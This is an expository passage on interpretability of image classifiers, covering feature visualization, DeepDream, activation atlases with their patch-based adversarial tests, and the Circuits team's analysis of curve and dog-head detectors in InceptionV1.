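They inverted every layer of a close copy of AlexNet for 100 photographs. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers resembled the original photograph but became blurrier in deeper layers. Those from the fully connected layers contained similar parts in different arrangements. For a photograph of a flamingo, the last layers gave several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes. So these layers kept more information about what was in the photograph than about where it was.

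The most readable images were not the most accurate. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured error as the distance between a reconstruction's activations and the photograph's, given as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of two photographs. In the last layer, the error was 5.3% with a weak penalty and 8.5% with one 100 times stronger. They used the strong penalty anyway, because with a very weak one the images barely resembled anything natural. All these reconstructions produce nearly the same activations as the photograph, and the penalty determines which of them we see.

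### Choosing penalties by eye

Yosinski and colleagues optimized images for single neurons and output categories in a network almost identical to AlexNet. After each gradient step, they altered the image in up to four ways: shrinking all pixel values slightly, blurring the image, zeroing the pixels with the smallest values, and zeroing those that contributed least to the activation. Without the last two, the search tends to fill the image with faint patterns, since almost any pixel can raise the activation a little.

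They tried 300 random combinations of settings and picked four by looking at the results. The one they considered best used only a blur after every fourth step and a very slight shrinking of pixel values. In their experience, a viewer could nearly always guess which output category a set of these images represented.

At least some of what the images show must come from the network. A blur affects only nearby pixels, but the images for beetle categories had a coherent structure more than 100 pixels wide.

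The optimized images also partly showed that one layer 5 neuron responded to flowers, though none of its nine top photographs contained any. The neuron seemed to detect dog faces, but when Yosinski and colleagues watched its activations on a live webcam, it also responded to flowers on a blanket.

### DeepDream and shifting the image

*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, June 2015) presented the technique that became known as DeepDream. DeepDream starts from any image, such as a photograph, and amplifies whatever a layer already detects in it. If the layer weakly detects a dog in a cloud, each step makes the cloud look more like a dog. The method maximizes the sum of the squares of the layer's activations. The gradient of a square is proportional to the activation, so an activation of 10 gets ten times the weight of an activation of 1.

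The layer names on an artist's page, *Deepdream prototypes* (2015), show that Google's code ran on Inception layers. The page describes hybrids such as "puppy slugs" and "camel-birds". The many dogs probably reflect the training data, since about 130 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are dogs and cats.

DeepDream images mix the responses of a whole layer, so they show little about any one neuron. But the project introduced jitter, which most later methods adopted. Jitter shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step. A one-pixel shift inverts a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, so a later step may undo what an earlier one added. The same shift hardly affects a dog's head that is 100 pixels wide. Small random rotations and changes of size work similarly.

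### Learned image generators

Smoothness is a crude description of photographs. In 2016, Nguyen and several co-authors, working mainly with a copy of AlexNet, published methods that use a trained model of photographs instead. One method uses a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a realistic image. The search changes only z to maximize the activation a(G(z)), keeping both the generator and the network being visualized fixed. Static is very unlikely because the generator produces little that doesn't resemble its training images.

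Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained networks to turn activations back into images and found that they could recover colours and rough contours even from the final class probabilities. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that such a network is several orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent but must be trained separately for each layer it inverts.

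Generators produce the most photographic images, but they also add the most content that comes from their training rather than from the neuron being visualized. For example, if a neuron responds only to lips, a generator trained on photographs of people may well produce a whole face, because lips rarely appear in those photographs without a nose above them.

*I know it when I see it* (2017) objects more broadly that every such constraint imposes an interpretation on the network in advance, by expressing what it has learned in terms of natural images. This is true, but some constraints supply much more of the picture than others, and blurring can't add details such as a nose.

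*Feature Visualization* sorts the constraints into three families. Limits on contrast, such as the squared norm, belong to none of them.

| Family | Examples | Early use | What it can do to the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency penalties | total variation, blurring | copies of AlexNet | soften edges and textures that the neuron really responds to |
| Robustness to small transformations | jitter, rotation, rescaling | Inception networks | hide that a neuron responds only to an exact position, angle or size |
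| Learned priors | image generators | a copy of AlexNet | add things that usually appear together in photographs |

### Searching in frequencies instead of pixels

Blurring the image weakens real edges along with the noise. Mordvintsev found that evening out the frequencies in the gradient, rather than in the image, greatly improved images optimized to activate neurons. Olah then explained this as ordinary gradient optimization with the image expressed in different variables.

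Any image is a sum of waves. A wave of frequency 1 goes from light to dark and back once across the image, and a wave of frequency 50 does so 50 times. In photographs, a wave's strength falls roughly as 1/f, where f is its frequency. So instead of pixel values, the search can store a number z for each wave and use z/f as the wave's strength. The stored numbers then all have about the same typical size.

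Suppose the activation rises by g for each unit of a wave's strength. It rises by only g/f for each unit of z, because a unit of z adds only 1/f to the strength. A gradient step of size η therefore changes z by η · g/f. Turning z back into strength divides by f again, so the wave changes by η · g/f². With η and g both equal to 1, the steps are:

| Frequency f | Change in the stored number z | Change in the wave's strength |
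|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |

With equal gradients, the wave of frequency 50 moves 1/2500 as far as the wave of frequency 1. Even if its gradient were a hundred times as large, it would move only 1/25 as far.

These figures are for plain gradient steps. The published images of InceptionV1 were made with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts each variable's step to the size of its recent gradients. This largely cancels one of the two divisions by f, so the wave of frequency 50 moves about 1/50 as far.

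The change of variables doesn't rule out any image, so a sharp edge can still form if the gradient keeps pushing towards it. In principle, the best image is the same as before. But the objective has many local peaks and the search stops after a limited number of steps, so the change of variables affects which image the search reaches. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the new variables only speed up the search or also act as a constraint. The new variables still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns when all the other constraints were switched off.

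Red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so the 2017 method also replaces them with three combinations that are uncorrelated in the training images.

### The 2017 recipe for InceptionV1

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined the new variables with random transformations and did not need a learned generator. For most of their images, they used these steps:

1. Start from random noise, stored as frequencies and uncorrelated colours.
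2. Convert it to pixels and pad the edges by 16 pixels.
3. Shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, and shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
4. Crop the padding, run the image through InceptionV1, and read off the chosen channel's activation over all positions.
5. Send the gradient back to the stored frequencies and update them with Adam, at a learning rate of 0.05.
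6. Repeat for 2,560 steps, with new random transformations each time.

An image was published for every channel of InceptionV1. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) announced Lucid, a software library with notebooks that let anyone reproduce such images by clicking a button. Making the images now took almost no human labour, but people still had to decide what they showed.

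### Several images for one neuron

The nine searches that Erhan and colleagues ran for each neuron mostly agreed, so one picture seemed to be enough. But when Yosinski and colleagues started from different noise on AlexNet, the images varied more in higher layers, with a large jump at the first fully connected layer. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune looked for more variety by starting from different kinds of photographs. According to *Feature Visualization*, this had limited success.

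The 2017 article instead optimizes several images at once and adds a diversity term to the objective, which rewards the images for being different. To compare them, it computes a table called a Gram matrix for each image. The entry for channels i and j is

G(i, j) = Σ h_i(x, y) · h_j(x, y)

where h_i(x, y) is channel i's activation at position (x, y) and the sum runs over all positions. An entry is large if the two channels are active in the same places. Moving an object across the image leaves the matrix about the same, so the search can't satisfy the diversity term simply by shifting things around.

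The diversity term is the negative of the cosine similarity between the matrices, summed over all pairs of images. For example, if two channels both have an activation of 1 at the same position and 0 elsewhere in one image, all four entries of its matrix are 1. If only the first channel is active in another image, the entries are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The cosine similarity between these two matrices is 0.5, compared with 1 for two identical ones.

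One neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1 responded to several types of ball, though its single optimized image had not made this clear. Images optimized for another neuron showed cats, foxes and cars. This second neuron was polysemantic, meaning that it responded to several unrelated things, which suggested that single neurons may not be the natural units for understanding a network. Optimizing for a "black and white" neuron and a "mosaic" neuron together produced a black-and-white mosaic. Random combinations of neurons also often produced interpretable images, but less often than single neurons did.

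The diversity term can also mislead, because pushing the images to differ sometimes adds unrelated details, such as eyes. Nor does it necessarily separate the categories a person would. For the ball neuron, one might want separate images of footballs, golf balls and tennis balls, but nothing in the objective requires this. Dataset examples provide a check, as they did for the neuron that turned out to detect fur.

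### Settings tuned on one network

The recipe's designers developed its settings on InceptionV1 and judged the results mostly by eye. They acknowledged that their variables were hard to compare fairly with ordinary pixels because the outcome depends on so many settings. Yosinski and colleagues had also chosen their penalties by eye, on a copy of AlexNet. Nobody had shown that settings that gave clear pictures on one network would do so on another.

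Some of the numbers may well depend on the network's design. Neighbouring positions in InceptionV1's last layers are 32 pixels apart in the input image, so the first shift of up to 16 pixels moves the image by at most half that distance. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, uses patches 16 pixels wide, so the same shift can move the image by a whole patch.

Eight years later, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, still wrote that the use of such methods across different architectures was underexplored. They ran a version that used image frequencies and random transformations for 1,000 steps on three convolutional networks and the transformer ViT-B/16. For the output category "ladybug", all four networks produced images with red and black spots. The transformer's images were more abstract and diffuse, with no clear boundaries.

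Zhu and Cangelosi attribute the difference to the transformer's design, which combines information from the whole image instead of using local filters. Methods developed on convolutional networks may also suit transformers badly, and later repairs such as MACO change the constraint itself. The images alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because blur could come from either the neuron or the optimization settings.

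## Can one map show everything a layer has learned?

By 2018 anyone could make an optimized image of every neuron in InceptionV1. But neurons rarely fire alone, so a gallery of these images leaves out much of what a layer represents. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) compares neurons to letters. The alphabet is enough to write English, but you learn far more about what English can express by seeing how letters form words. Researchers can't visualize every combination of neurons either. Mixed4c, a layer in the middle of InceptionV1, has 512 neurons and therefore 130,816 pairs, before counting larger groups.

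The activation atlas shows only combinations that occur in photographs. It places similar combinations close together on a flat map and fills the map with optimized images. This combines two earlier methods. Olah and Satyanarayan's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had visualized the activations at each position of a single photograph. In 2014, Andrej Karpathy had arranged whole photographs by their activations, which shows which photographs a network treats as similar, but viewers have to guess why.

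### From a million photographs to a map

Carter and colleagues built a separate atlas for each layer:

1. Run one million randomly chosen ImageNet training photographs through InceptionV1.
2. Pick one random position in each photograph, away from the edges, and record the activations of all the layer's neurons there. In mixed4c this gives a vector of 512 numbers.
3. Give each vector two coordinates with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar vectors close together on a plane.
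4. Draw a grid over the plane and average the vectors in each cell.
5. Use feature inversion to make an image for each average.
6. Put the image in its cell, and label it with the category that the cell's vectors support most.

*Simple Activation Atlas*, a notebook that reproduces the method, uses 100,000 vectors and a grid of 20 by 20 cells, an average of 250 per cell. It skips cells with ten vectors or fewer. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 vectors were often sufficient.

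Feature inversion originally minimized the distance between two sets of activations. The atlas uses a different objective, which mostly rewards an image for activating the neurons in the right proportions. The search maximizes

(h · v) · cos(h, v)ⁿ

where v is the cell's average vector, h is the vector that the image produces at one position, and cos(h, v) is the cosine of the angle between them. The notebook sets n to 4.

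Suppose a layer has two neurons and the cell's average is (1, 1). One image produces the activations (10, 0) and another produces (4, 4). The dot product h · v is 10 for the first image and 8 for the second, so the first would score higher on the dot product alone, even though it activates only one of the two neurons. The cosines are about 0.71 and 1, and their fourth powers are 0.25 and 1. Multiplying these by the dot products gives a full objective of 2.5 for the first image and 8 for the second.

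The other change is whitening, which corrects for neurons that usually have large activations or usually fire together. The notebook multiplies v by the inverse of a matrix of the average product of each pair of neurons' activations. If two neurons are uncorrelated and typically fire at 10 and 1, this divides their entries in v by 100 and 1. A typical activation of either neuron then adds about the same amount to the dot product. Carter and colleagues found that whitening can improve the images, but did not fully understand why.

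### The linear approximation behind the labels

To label a cell, Carter and colleagues estimate how much each of its vectors contributes to each category's score before the softmax. The estimate for category c is

h · ∂s_c/∂h

where s_c is the score and the derivative tells how fast the score changes as each neuron's activation rises. Take a vector with activations of 2 and 3. If the score for "sandbar" rises by 0.5 per unit of the first neuron and falls by 0.1 per unit of the second, the estimated contribution is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7.

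This is a linear approximation, because it assumes that the score would keep changing at the same rate if the activations fell to zero. This holds for the last layer, mixed5b, where only averaging and a weighted sum remain. Earlier layers have ReLUs and max-pooling between them and the score, so the rate can change as the activations fall.

Each cell's label comes from averaging these estimates over all its vectors, which came from photographs with different surroundings. In early layers the averages are small and the top category is fairly arbitrary, because a texture without its context is weak evidence of the category.

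### What the maps showed across layers

One side of the mixed4c atlas runs from animal heads at the top, through fur and the backs of four-legged animals, legs and feet on various kinds of ground, and bare ground, down to beaches and water. The water cells mix lakes with oceans, and they support "starfish" and "sea lion" although their images show no animals. The other side has many forms of text and many images of people. Few ImageNet categories are for people, so the cells showing people support things that people wear or use, such as "bow tie" and "flute". Skin colour in these cells is quite uniform, and Carter and colleagues suspected that the training photographs were the cause.

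The atlases of successive layers support the progression from textures to objects that Zeiler and Fergus reported for AlexNet. The cells that support "cabbage" show nonspecific textures in the early layer mixed3b, leaves that could belong to many plants in mixed4c, and leaves curled into a ball in mixed5b. Some concepts also merge in later layers. Sand and water are separate in mixed4c, where both support "sandbar", but mixed5b has cells that combine them. All these layers belong to one network, so the comparison shows the effect of a layer's position but can't show whether larger networks differ.

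### Maps for a single category

An atlas can also show how the network recognizes one category. Carter and colleagues faded out every cell that contributed little to the "fireboat" score. In mixed4d, one layer after mixed4c, three groups of cells remained visible, showing windows, cranes and water. The windows supported "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", and the main difference between the two categories was whether the background showed water or buildings.

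They also made class atlases, which show only the activations relevant to one category, in a new arrangement. One way to choose these is to keep activations that support the category more than any other. For "snorkel", this gives ocean, underwater scenes and colourful masks, but it can miss fish, which may support a fish category more. Another way is to keep every activation that adds enough to the snorkel score. Carter (2019), announcing the work in a Google blog post with the same title, describes a class atlas for "ibex" that contains horns and brown fur as well as rocky hillsides, and one for "artichoke" that contains purple flowers, probably the plant's blossoms.

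Carter and colleagues also compared pairs of categories, placing activations further left or right according to which category they supported more. When they compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", something round, shiny and metallic appeared on the scuba side. It also strongly supported "steam locomotive", so they concluded that the network was using the same detector for locomotives and air tanks. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", the shark side had something that looked like a baseball, whose red stitching resembles a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

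### Predicting which object will change the label

These readings of ambiguous pictures might have been plausible but wrong, so Carter and colleagues tested them by pasting objects into photographs. If the network uses one detector for stitching and shark mouths, then adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale should make "great white shark" more likely. In their example, a small baseball changed the top label to "great white shark", while a larger one changed it to "baseball".

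In the comparison between "frying pan" and "wok", noodles appeared on the wok side. According to OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, adding noodles to the corner of a frying pan photograph fools the network 45% of the time. The training photographs probably contained more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles. Attacks that exploit a shared detector, as the baseball does, often worked better, and some succeeded as often as 93% of the time, though OpenAI does not say which objects reached that rate.

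For a broader test, Carter and colleagues took ten sample patches for each comparison and pasted them into 1,000 training photographs of the original category. The label changed to the predicted one for about two in five photographs, and for about one in two when they chose the best corner and size for each photograph.

This is much stronger evidence than a readable picture, because the atlas pointed to a specific change to the input and the network often responded as predicted. The noodles were also a weaker attack in the example photograph, as expected from their position nearer the middle of the comparison.

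The test still leaves some doubt about how much the atlas contributed. Carter and colleagues compared their patches with random noise to check that the patches did more than cover up the original object. They did not test ordinary objects chosen without the atlas, which would show how often any pasted object produces the target label. They also acknowledged that some comparisons yield no useful patch, that some atlas images have no effect when pasted, and that they had tested only one network.

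Later work looked for such weaknesses with less human effort. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, published in 2021, tested a method based on feature visualization on Indian and African elephants and found no sign that it could suggest useful objects to paste. The two categories share many features, so there may be little for a person to notice. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the search in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. Their program makes artificial patches that fool the classifier, then looks for natural images that produce similar activations. It reproduced earlier copy-and-paste attacks on an ImageNet classifier and found hundreds of other weaknesses that are easy to describe. Carter and colleagues had expected a different approach to be better for a systematic search. But Casper's program starts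 from a classifier's mistakes, so it gives no overview of a layer.

### What averaging and flattening lose

An atlas can't show everything a layer has learned, partly because each image represents an average. Suppose half the vectors in a cell are (10, 0) and the other half are (0, 10). Their average is (5, 5), a combination that may not occur in any photograph, and the optimized image would blend the two features. A finer grid reduces this problem but gives people more images to examine. Some published atlases switch to a finer grid as the viewer zooms in.

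Clustering the original vectors would keep each average close to activations that the network produces. Carter and colleagues tried three clustering methods but found the resulting images less interpretable. They also wanted a map that viewers could zoom into. Because they chose their approach partly for readability, the clearer images may not be the more faithful ones.

Reducing 512 dimensions to two also distorts distances. The mixed4c atlas has a smooth path from one person to a crowd, and another from water to beach to rocky cliffs, but Carter and colleagues warn that they don't know what these paths look like in the original space. Changing UMAP's settings can produce a different map, and so can using t-SNE, another layout algorithm.

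*TopoAct* (2019) tried to recover some of the lost structure from 300,000 InceptionV1 activation vectors. It grouped the vectors into overlapping clusters and linked clusters that shared members. The resulting graphs contained branches and loops that are hard to detect in an ordinary flat layout. *TopoAct* still used averaged activations to produce its optimized images, and some of those images remained hard to interpret.

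The sample of photographs also limits what the atlas can show. If a feature appears in one photograph in 10,000 and covers a twentieth of the positions there, a million photographs will give about five vectors that contain it. The notebook would skip a cell with so few vectors, and in a fuller cell they would be lost in the average. A feature that never appears in the sample can't appear in the atlas. Neither can a combination of features that the network could represent but no sampled photograph produces, so the atlas gives little help in working out how features combine.

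Even with a good atlas, a viewer has to recognize what it shows. Someone who did not notice the baseball would have had no reason to test one.

### How the cost grows

Making an atlas took Carter and colleagues between several minutes and several hours. The cost depends on different things at different stages:

| Stage | What makes it grow |
|---|---|
| Collecting activations | the number of photographs and the computation per photograph |
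| Storing them | photographs × neurons × layers; one million vectors from mixed4c take about 2 gigabytes |
| Arranging the map | mainly the number of vectors, once for each layer |
| Optimizing the images | the number of cells and the computation needed to reach the layer |
| Reading the map | the number of cells, layers and categories that someone inspects |

Most of this is manageable on a larger network. The notebook makes at most 400 images for mixed4c and optimizes each for 512 steps. In total, that is less than a sixth of the steps needed to visualize all 512 neurons with the 2017 recipe. A layer with five times as many neurons could still have a 400-cell atlas. But if it represented five times as many features, each cell would have to summarize more of them, so the atlas could lose detail even though the number of optimization steps stayed the same.

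The human work grows fastest when people compare categories, as Carter and colleagues did to find the baseball. ImageNet's 1,000 categories form 499,500 pairs, and each pair could have a map in every layer.

### Maps of newer models

Atlases are also a poor way to test whether larger networks have clearer features. Carter and colleagues note that atlases of two slightly different models are hard to compare. Even in neighbouring layers of one network, similar features appear in unrelated places on the atlases. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) nevertheless used the same method to study width, the number of neurons in a layer.

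The recipe also depends on feature inversion, which may not give readable images on newer designs. *VITAL* (2025) compared several methods for visualizing output categories and judged that most had difficulty producing interpretable images for vision transformers and for ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design. *VITAL* was promoting its own method, but its assessment is consistent with the blurry transformer images that Zhu and Cangelosi obtained.

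Researchers have since mapped vision transformers by extracting separate concepts from the activations instead of averaging whole vectors. *Beyond Scalars* (2024) made such maps, which it calls concept atlases, for DINO, a Meta model trained on unlabelled images. Many concepts in layer 1 corresponded to colours, most in layer 6 to textures, and those in layer 11 to more abstract ideas. The paper illustrated the concepts with whole ImageNet photographs, which did not show colours and other simple concepts well. It also measured distances between DINO's concepts and those of MAE, another model trained without labels, and used such distances to arrange concepts on a map, which goes some way towards solving the comparison problem.

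*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives an overview using categories instead of a map. It sorts features from an ordinary vision transformer, DINOv2 and CLIP into kinds such as lines, textures, positions and objects, with example images for each.

DinoVision, an interactive tool released with *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), is closer to an atlas and much larger. It uses UMAP to arrange 32,000 concepts from DINOv2, the successor to DINO, as points on a plane. Clicking a point shows where in an image the concept is active, and optional links connect concepts that often occur together, which the original atlas could not show. *Into the Rabbit Hull* advises caution about the map's large-scale clusters, because UMAP does not preserve structure well at that scale. At ten minutes per concept, one person working full time would need more than two and a half years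 to inspect them all.

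## Did pictures of neurons lead to an account of how they compute?

An activation atlas shows which combinations of features occur in a layer, but not how the network computes them, which depends on the weights. Beyond the first layer, a weight connects one numbered channel to another, and it means little until you know what both channels detect.

Optimized images helped to solve this problem. In 2020 and 2021, Chris Olah's team at OpenAI published the Circuits thread, a series of articles in Distill. The team used each neuron's optimized image as its label, then examined the weights between the labeled neurons. In a 2021 podcast interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah compares neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its instructions, which only make sense once you know what the variables store.

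### Three claims about neural networks

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, set out the three claims behind the series:

- Features are the basic units of a neural network, and people can understand them. Each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations, which can be a single neuron or a combination of several.
- The weights between features form circuits, and people can understand these too.
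- Similar features and circuits form in different networks, even when the networks learn different tasks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" deliberately stated its claims in a strong form, while allowing that some might be false. It modeled them on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. The paper had only anecdotal evidence that features recur across networks, based on a few simple features found in several of them.

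Many researchers doubted even the first claim. They agreed that the first layer contains edge detectors, but suspected that neurons said to detect ears or faces respond instead to something that appears alongside them. The team therefore started with curve detectors, which are only slightly more complex than edge detectors and are easy to test because a computer can draw any curve.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

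In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues studied ten neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each in a different orientation. These neurons are among the 480 in mixed3b, which the team counts as the network's fifth layer. The team tested this family in several ways and looked most closely at one neuron, 3b:379, named after its layer and channel number.

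Images optimized for these neurons always showed curves, even when a diversity term pushed the images to differ. This is evidence that curves themselves activate the neurons, rather than just something that accompanies them. But a neuron could still activate moderately in response to something else.

Cammarata sorted more than 800 ImageNet images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated neuron 3b:379. He labeled each image as having a curve in the neuron's preferred orientation, an imperfect curve in that orientation, no curve, or a curve turned more than 45 degrees away. The sample drew equally from each range of activation, so the rare strong activations were well represented. The labels matched the activations well, and the strongest activations reliably came from images with curves.

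The weak activations are harder to interpret. The neuron is active in only about 11% of cases, usually weakly, and Cammarata could see no curve in many of the images that activate it weakly. To judge how much weak activations matter, the team multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurs, which gives its contribution to the neuron's average activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on 1% of images and 0.1 on another 50%. The strong activations add 0.1 to the average and the weak ones add 0.05.

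By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379. Cammarata and colleagues suggest that the rest comes from labelling errors and noisy images. That may be right, but 45% is a lot to explain this way. The figure is better evidence that the neuron mainly detects curves than that it detects only curves.

The team had some evidence of labelling errors. Multiplying each activation in the previous layer by its weight gives exactly what each earlier neuron contributed to the value of 3b:379 before the ReLU. The team turned these contributions into an optimized image for each photograph. Many of the photographs that most strongly activated 3b:379 were of clocks, and the optimized images suggested that the neuron was responding to the clocks' curves. They also revealed faint curves in some photographs that Cammarata had labelled as having none. This check is not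 fully independent, because many of the earlier neurons with large weights detect lines and curves, so an image made from their contributions will tend to contain lines and curves.

Drawings avoid the labelling problem because whoever draws a curve knows its exact radius and orientation. Some simple drawn curves activated the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Sharp angles in the right orientation also activated it, but less than curves did, and rounding off the corner increased the activation. Straight edges activated it partially, possibly because it responds to them as curves with a very large radius.

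The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the neuron's activation by several standard deviations, so the neuron is less reliable than it appears from its optimized image.

Finally, the team rotated photographs that activated one of the ten neurons. As that neuron's activation fell, the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rose. Together the ten cover most orientations but leave two large gaps. Other neurons, which respond to curves in two orientations, help fill these gaps.

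The optimized images contain short lines at right angles to the curve, which the team calls combing. Their purpose remains unexplained. They could reflect wheel spokes and the marks on clock faces, help to detect fur, or just be a by-product of how the network detects curves.

### How the network builds a curve from edges

Some edge detectors in the first layer have positive weights on the left half and negative weights on the right, and others have the signs reversed. Suppose an edge that is bright on the left produces 4 in the first kind and −4 in the second, which the ReLU changes to 0. An edge that is dark on the left produces 0 and 4. A neuron in the second layer that adds the two outputs gets 4 in both cases, so it detects the edge whichever side is brighter. This helps explain why brightness and colour have so little effect on the later curve detectors.

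The third layer combines these edges into lines and very small curves. The fourth, mixed3a, has larger "early" curve detectors, and mixed3b combines early curves and lines into the ten final curve detectors.

Olah and colleagues show this last step in the weights. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a final one with the same orientation. The positive weights lie along a curve, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative, so each piece of the curve that the early detector responds to increases the final detector's activation. Weights from early detectors with the opposite orientation are negative along the same curve.

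A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Say the weights are 1 at five positions for the matching early detector and −1 at the same positions for the opposite one, and the neuron's constant is −2:

| What the image contains | Weighted sum plus constant | Activation after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A complete curve that the matching detector finds at all five positions | 5 − 2 = 3 | 3 |
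| A line that it finds at only one position | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| A curve facing the other way | −5 − 2 = −7 | 0 |

The negative weights fit the team's tuning experiments, in which curve detectors in mixed3a also responded weakly to curves rotated by 180 degrees, but those in mixed3b did not.

A final detector with a different orientation has much the same pattern of weights, but rotated. Olah and colleagues call this symmetry "equivariance." Because of it, someone who understands how the network builds one curve detector mostly understands the other nine.

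Some circuits are simpler. One neuron in mixed3a is active only when the image contains little colour, because almost all its large weights are negative and connect it to colour detectors.

The method also revealed features nobody had thought to look for. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. This contrast helps identify an object's edge in photographs with a blurred background. Olah and colleagues were at first puzzled by these neurons, which suggests they were not simply finding what they expected.

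### Replacing learned weights with handwritten ones

If the team understood how InceptionV1 detects curves, they should have been able to build a curve detector without copying its weights. The conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a short Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, ending in curve detectors.

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared these handmade neurons with the learned ones by showing drawn curves to both. The two sets responded similarly over a range of radii and orientations. The handmade neurons worked less well with different colours and textures, which matter much more in photographs than in simple drawings.

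Olah said in the interview that handwritten weights can replace the matching part of the original network. In a 2019 comment on *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Gabriel Goh, a member of his team, had proposed the standard that an interpretable version of a network should be able to replace the original without affecting its final accuracy. Similar activations on drawn curves are a weaker result, because the rest of InceptionV1 also depends on how its curve detectors respond to photographs.

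The experiment shows that the algorithm the team described is enough to detect curves, but it can't show that InceptionV1 uses only that algorithm. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the learned circuit has many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

### Dog heads facing left and right

A four-layer circuit for dog heads shows that the method can also work on complex features. InceptionV1 has separate neurons for heads facing left and right, although it could have detected dog heads from eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. It builds up both kinds of neuron over three layers, and at each step the neurons for one direction inhibit those for the other. The circuit then combines the two in neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way.

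The positions of the weights make sense too. Neurons that detect a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side of the neck. When the circuit combines the two directions, its weights align the snout to the same place in both.

Editing the network gives more direct evidence. According to Olah's talk, when the team removed the detector for a right-facing head and neck, InceptionV1 misclassified animals facing right. This is a good test of a circuit because researchers can use the circuit to predict which photographs the edited network will get wrong. The same approach could test a circuit in a network of any size, as long as someone has found the circuit first.

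### Cars and a neuron for cats

A neuron in mixed4c detects cars. Its weights make it respond to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom, as a person might expect.

The next layer has no such neuron. Instead, the network spreads the car feature across several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This is called superposition, and Olah and colleagues suggest that it saves neurons for more important tasks. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can still distinguish them.

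This spreading produces polysemantic neurons such as 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

Olah and colleagues reject the idea that these have something in common that people overlook, such as a pair of round shapes that could be either eyes or headlights. The optimized images contain details specific to one subject, including whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork, which would not help activate a neuron that simply detected pairs of round shapes.

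In the car circuit, mixed4c has a neuron just for cars, and the network mixes cars with dogs only afterwards. A neuron that responds to both cars and animals therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a failure to separate them. This makes it more plausible that the cat and car responses of 4e:55 are also separate features, though it doesn't prove it, because the car circuit leads to different neurons.

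Polysemantic neurons make weights much harder to interpret. A positive weight from 4e:55 to a later neuron could mean that the later neuron responds to cats, cars, or both. If each neuron responds to three things, a single weight has nine possible interpretations. Olah and colleagues call this a major challenge for their approach. Gorton (2024) has since made some progress with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as sums of learned features, with more features than there are neurons. Gorton found that at least some of the uninterpretable neurons in InceptionV1's early layers help to represent interpretable features.

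### How much of InceptionV1 the team explained

Olah said in his talk that by mid-2020 the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well". His total exceeds the earlier count of 5,744 channels, which leaves out the channels inside each Inception module.

| Part of InceptionV1 | How much the team understood |
|---|---|
| All neurons | about 3,000 of 10,000 |
| Neurons in the first five layers | about 80% of 1,056 |
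| Parameters, in the largest circuit studied carefully | about 50,000 of 6.8 million |

Coverage was much lower in the later layers, which contain most of the network's neurons and its most complex features. Eighty percent of the first five layers is about 850 neurons, so the other 2,150 or so neurons covered were among the remaining 9,000, or roughly a quarter of them.

Researchers also studied some neurons far more than others. They spent only a few minutes on some, but wrote several articles mainly about the ten curve detectors. Olah noticed in mid-2018 that these detectors form a family, and the team first expected to understand them in a week. It took months, and *Curve Circuits* did not appear until January 2021. But Cammarata and colleagues say they understood the basics at first glance, and that this is usually possible for a family of neurons.

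Few people did this work. Olah's team at OpenAI had five members, and in mid-2020 about ten researchers at several institutions were working on circuits projects. Olah and colleagues say they spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons. They studied 3,000 neurons, so each probably took closer to an hour than the ten minutes assumed in the earlier estimate for larger networks. At an hour each, the neurons in a network of a hundred thousand would take one person about 50 years of full-time work, before any study of its circuits.

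The largest circuit contained less than 1% of InceptionV1's parameters. CLIP RN50x4's image encoder has about 1,700 times as many parameters as that circuit.

### Would the method scale?

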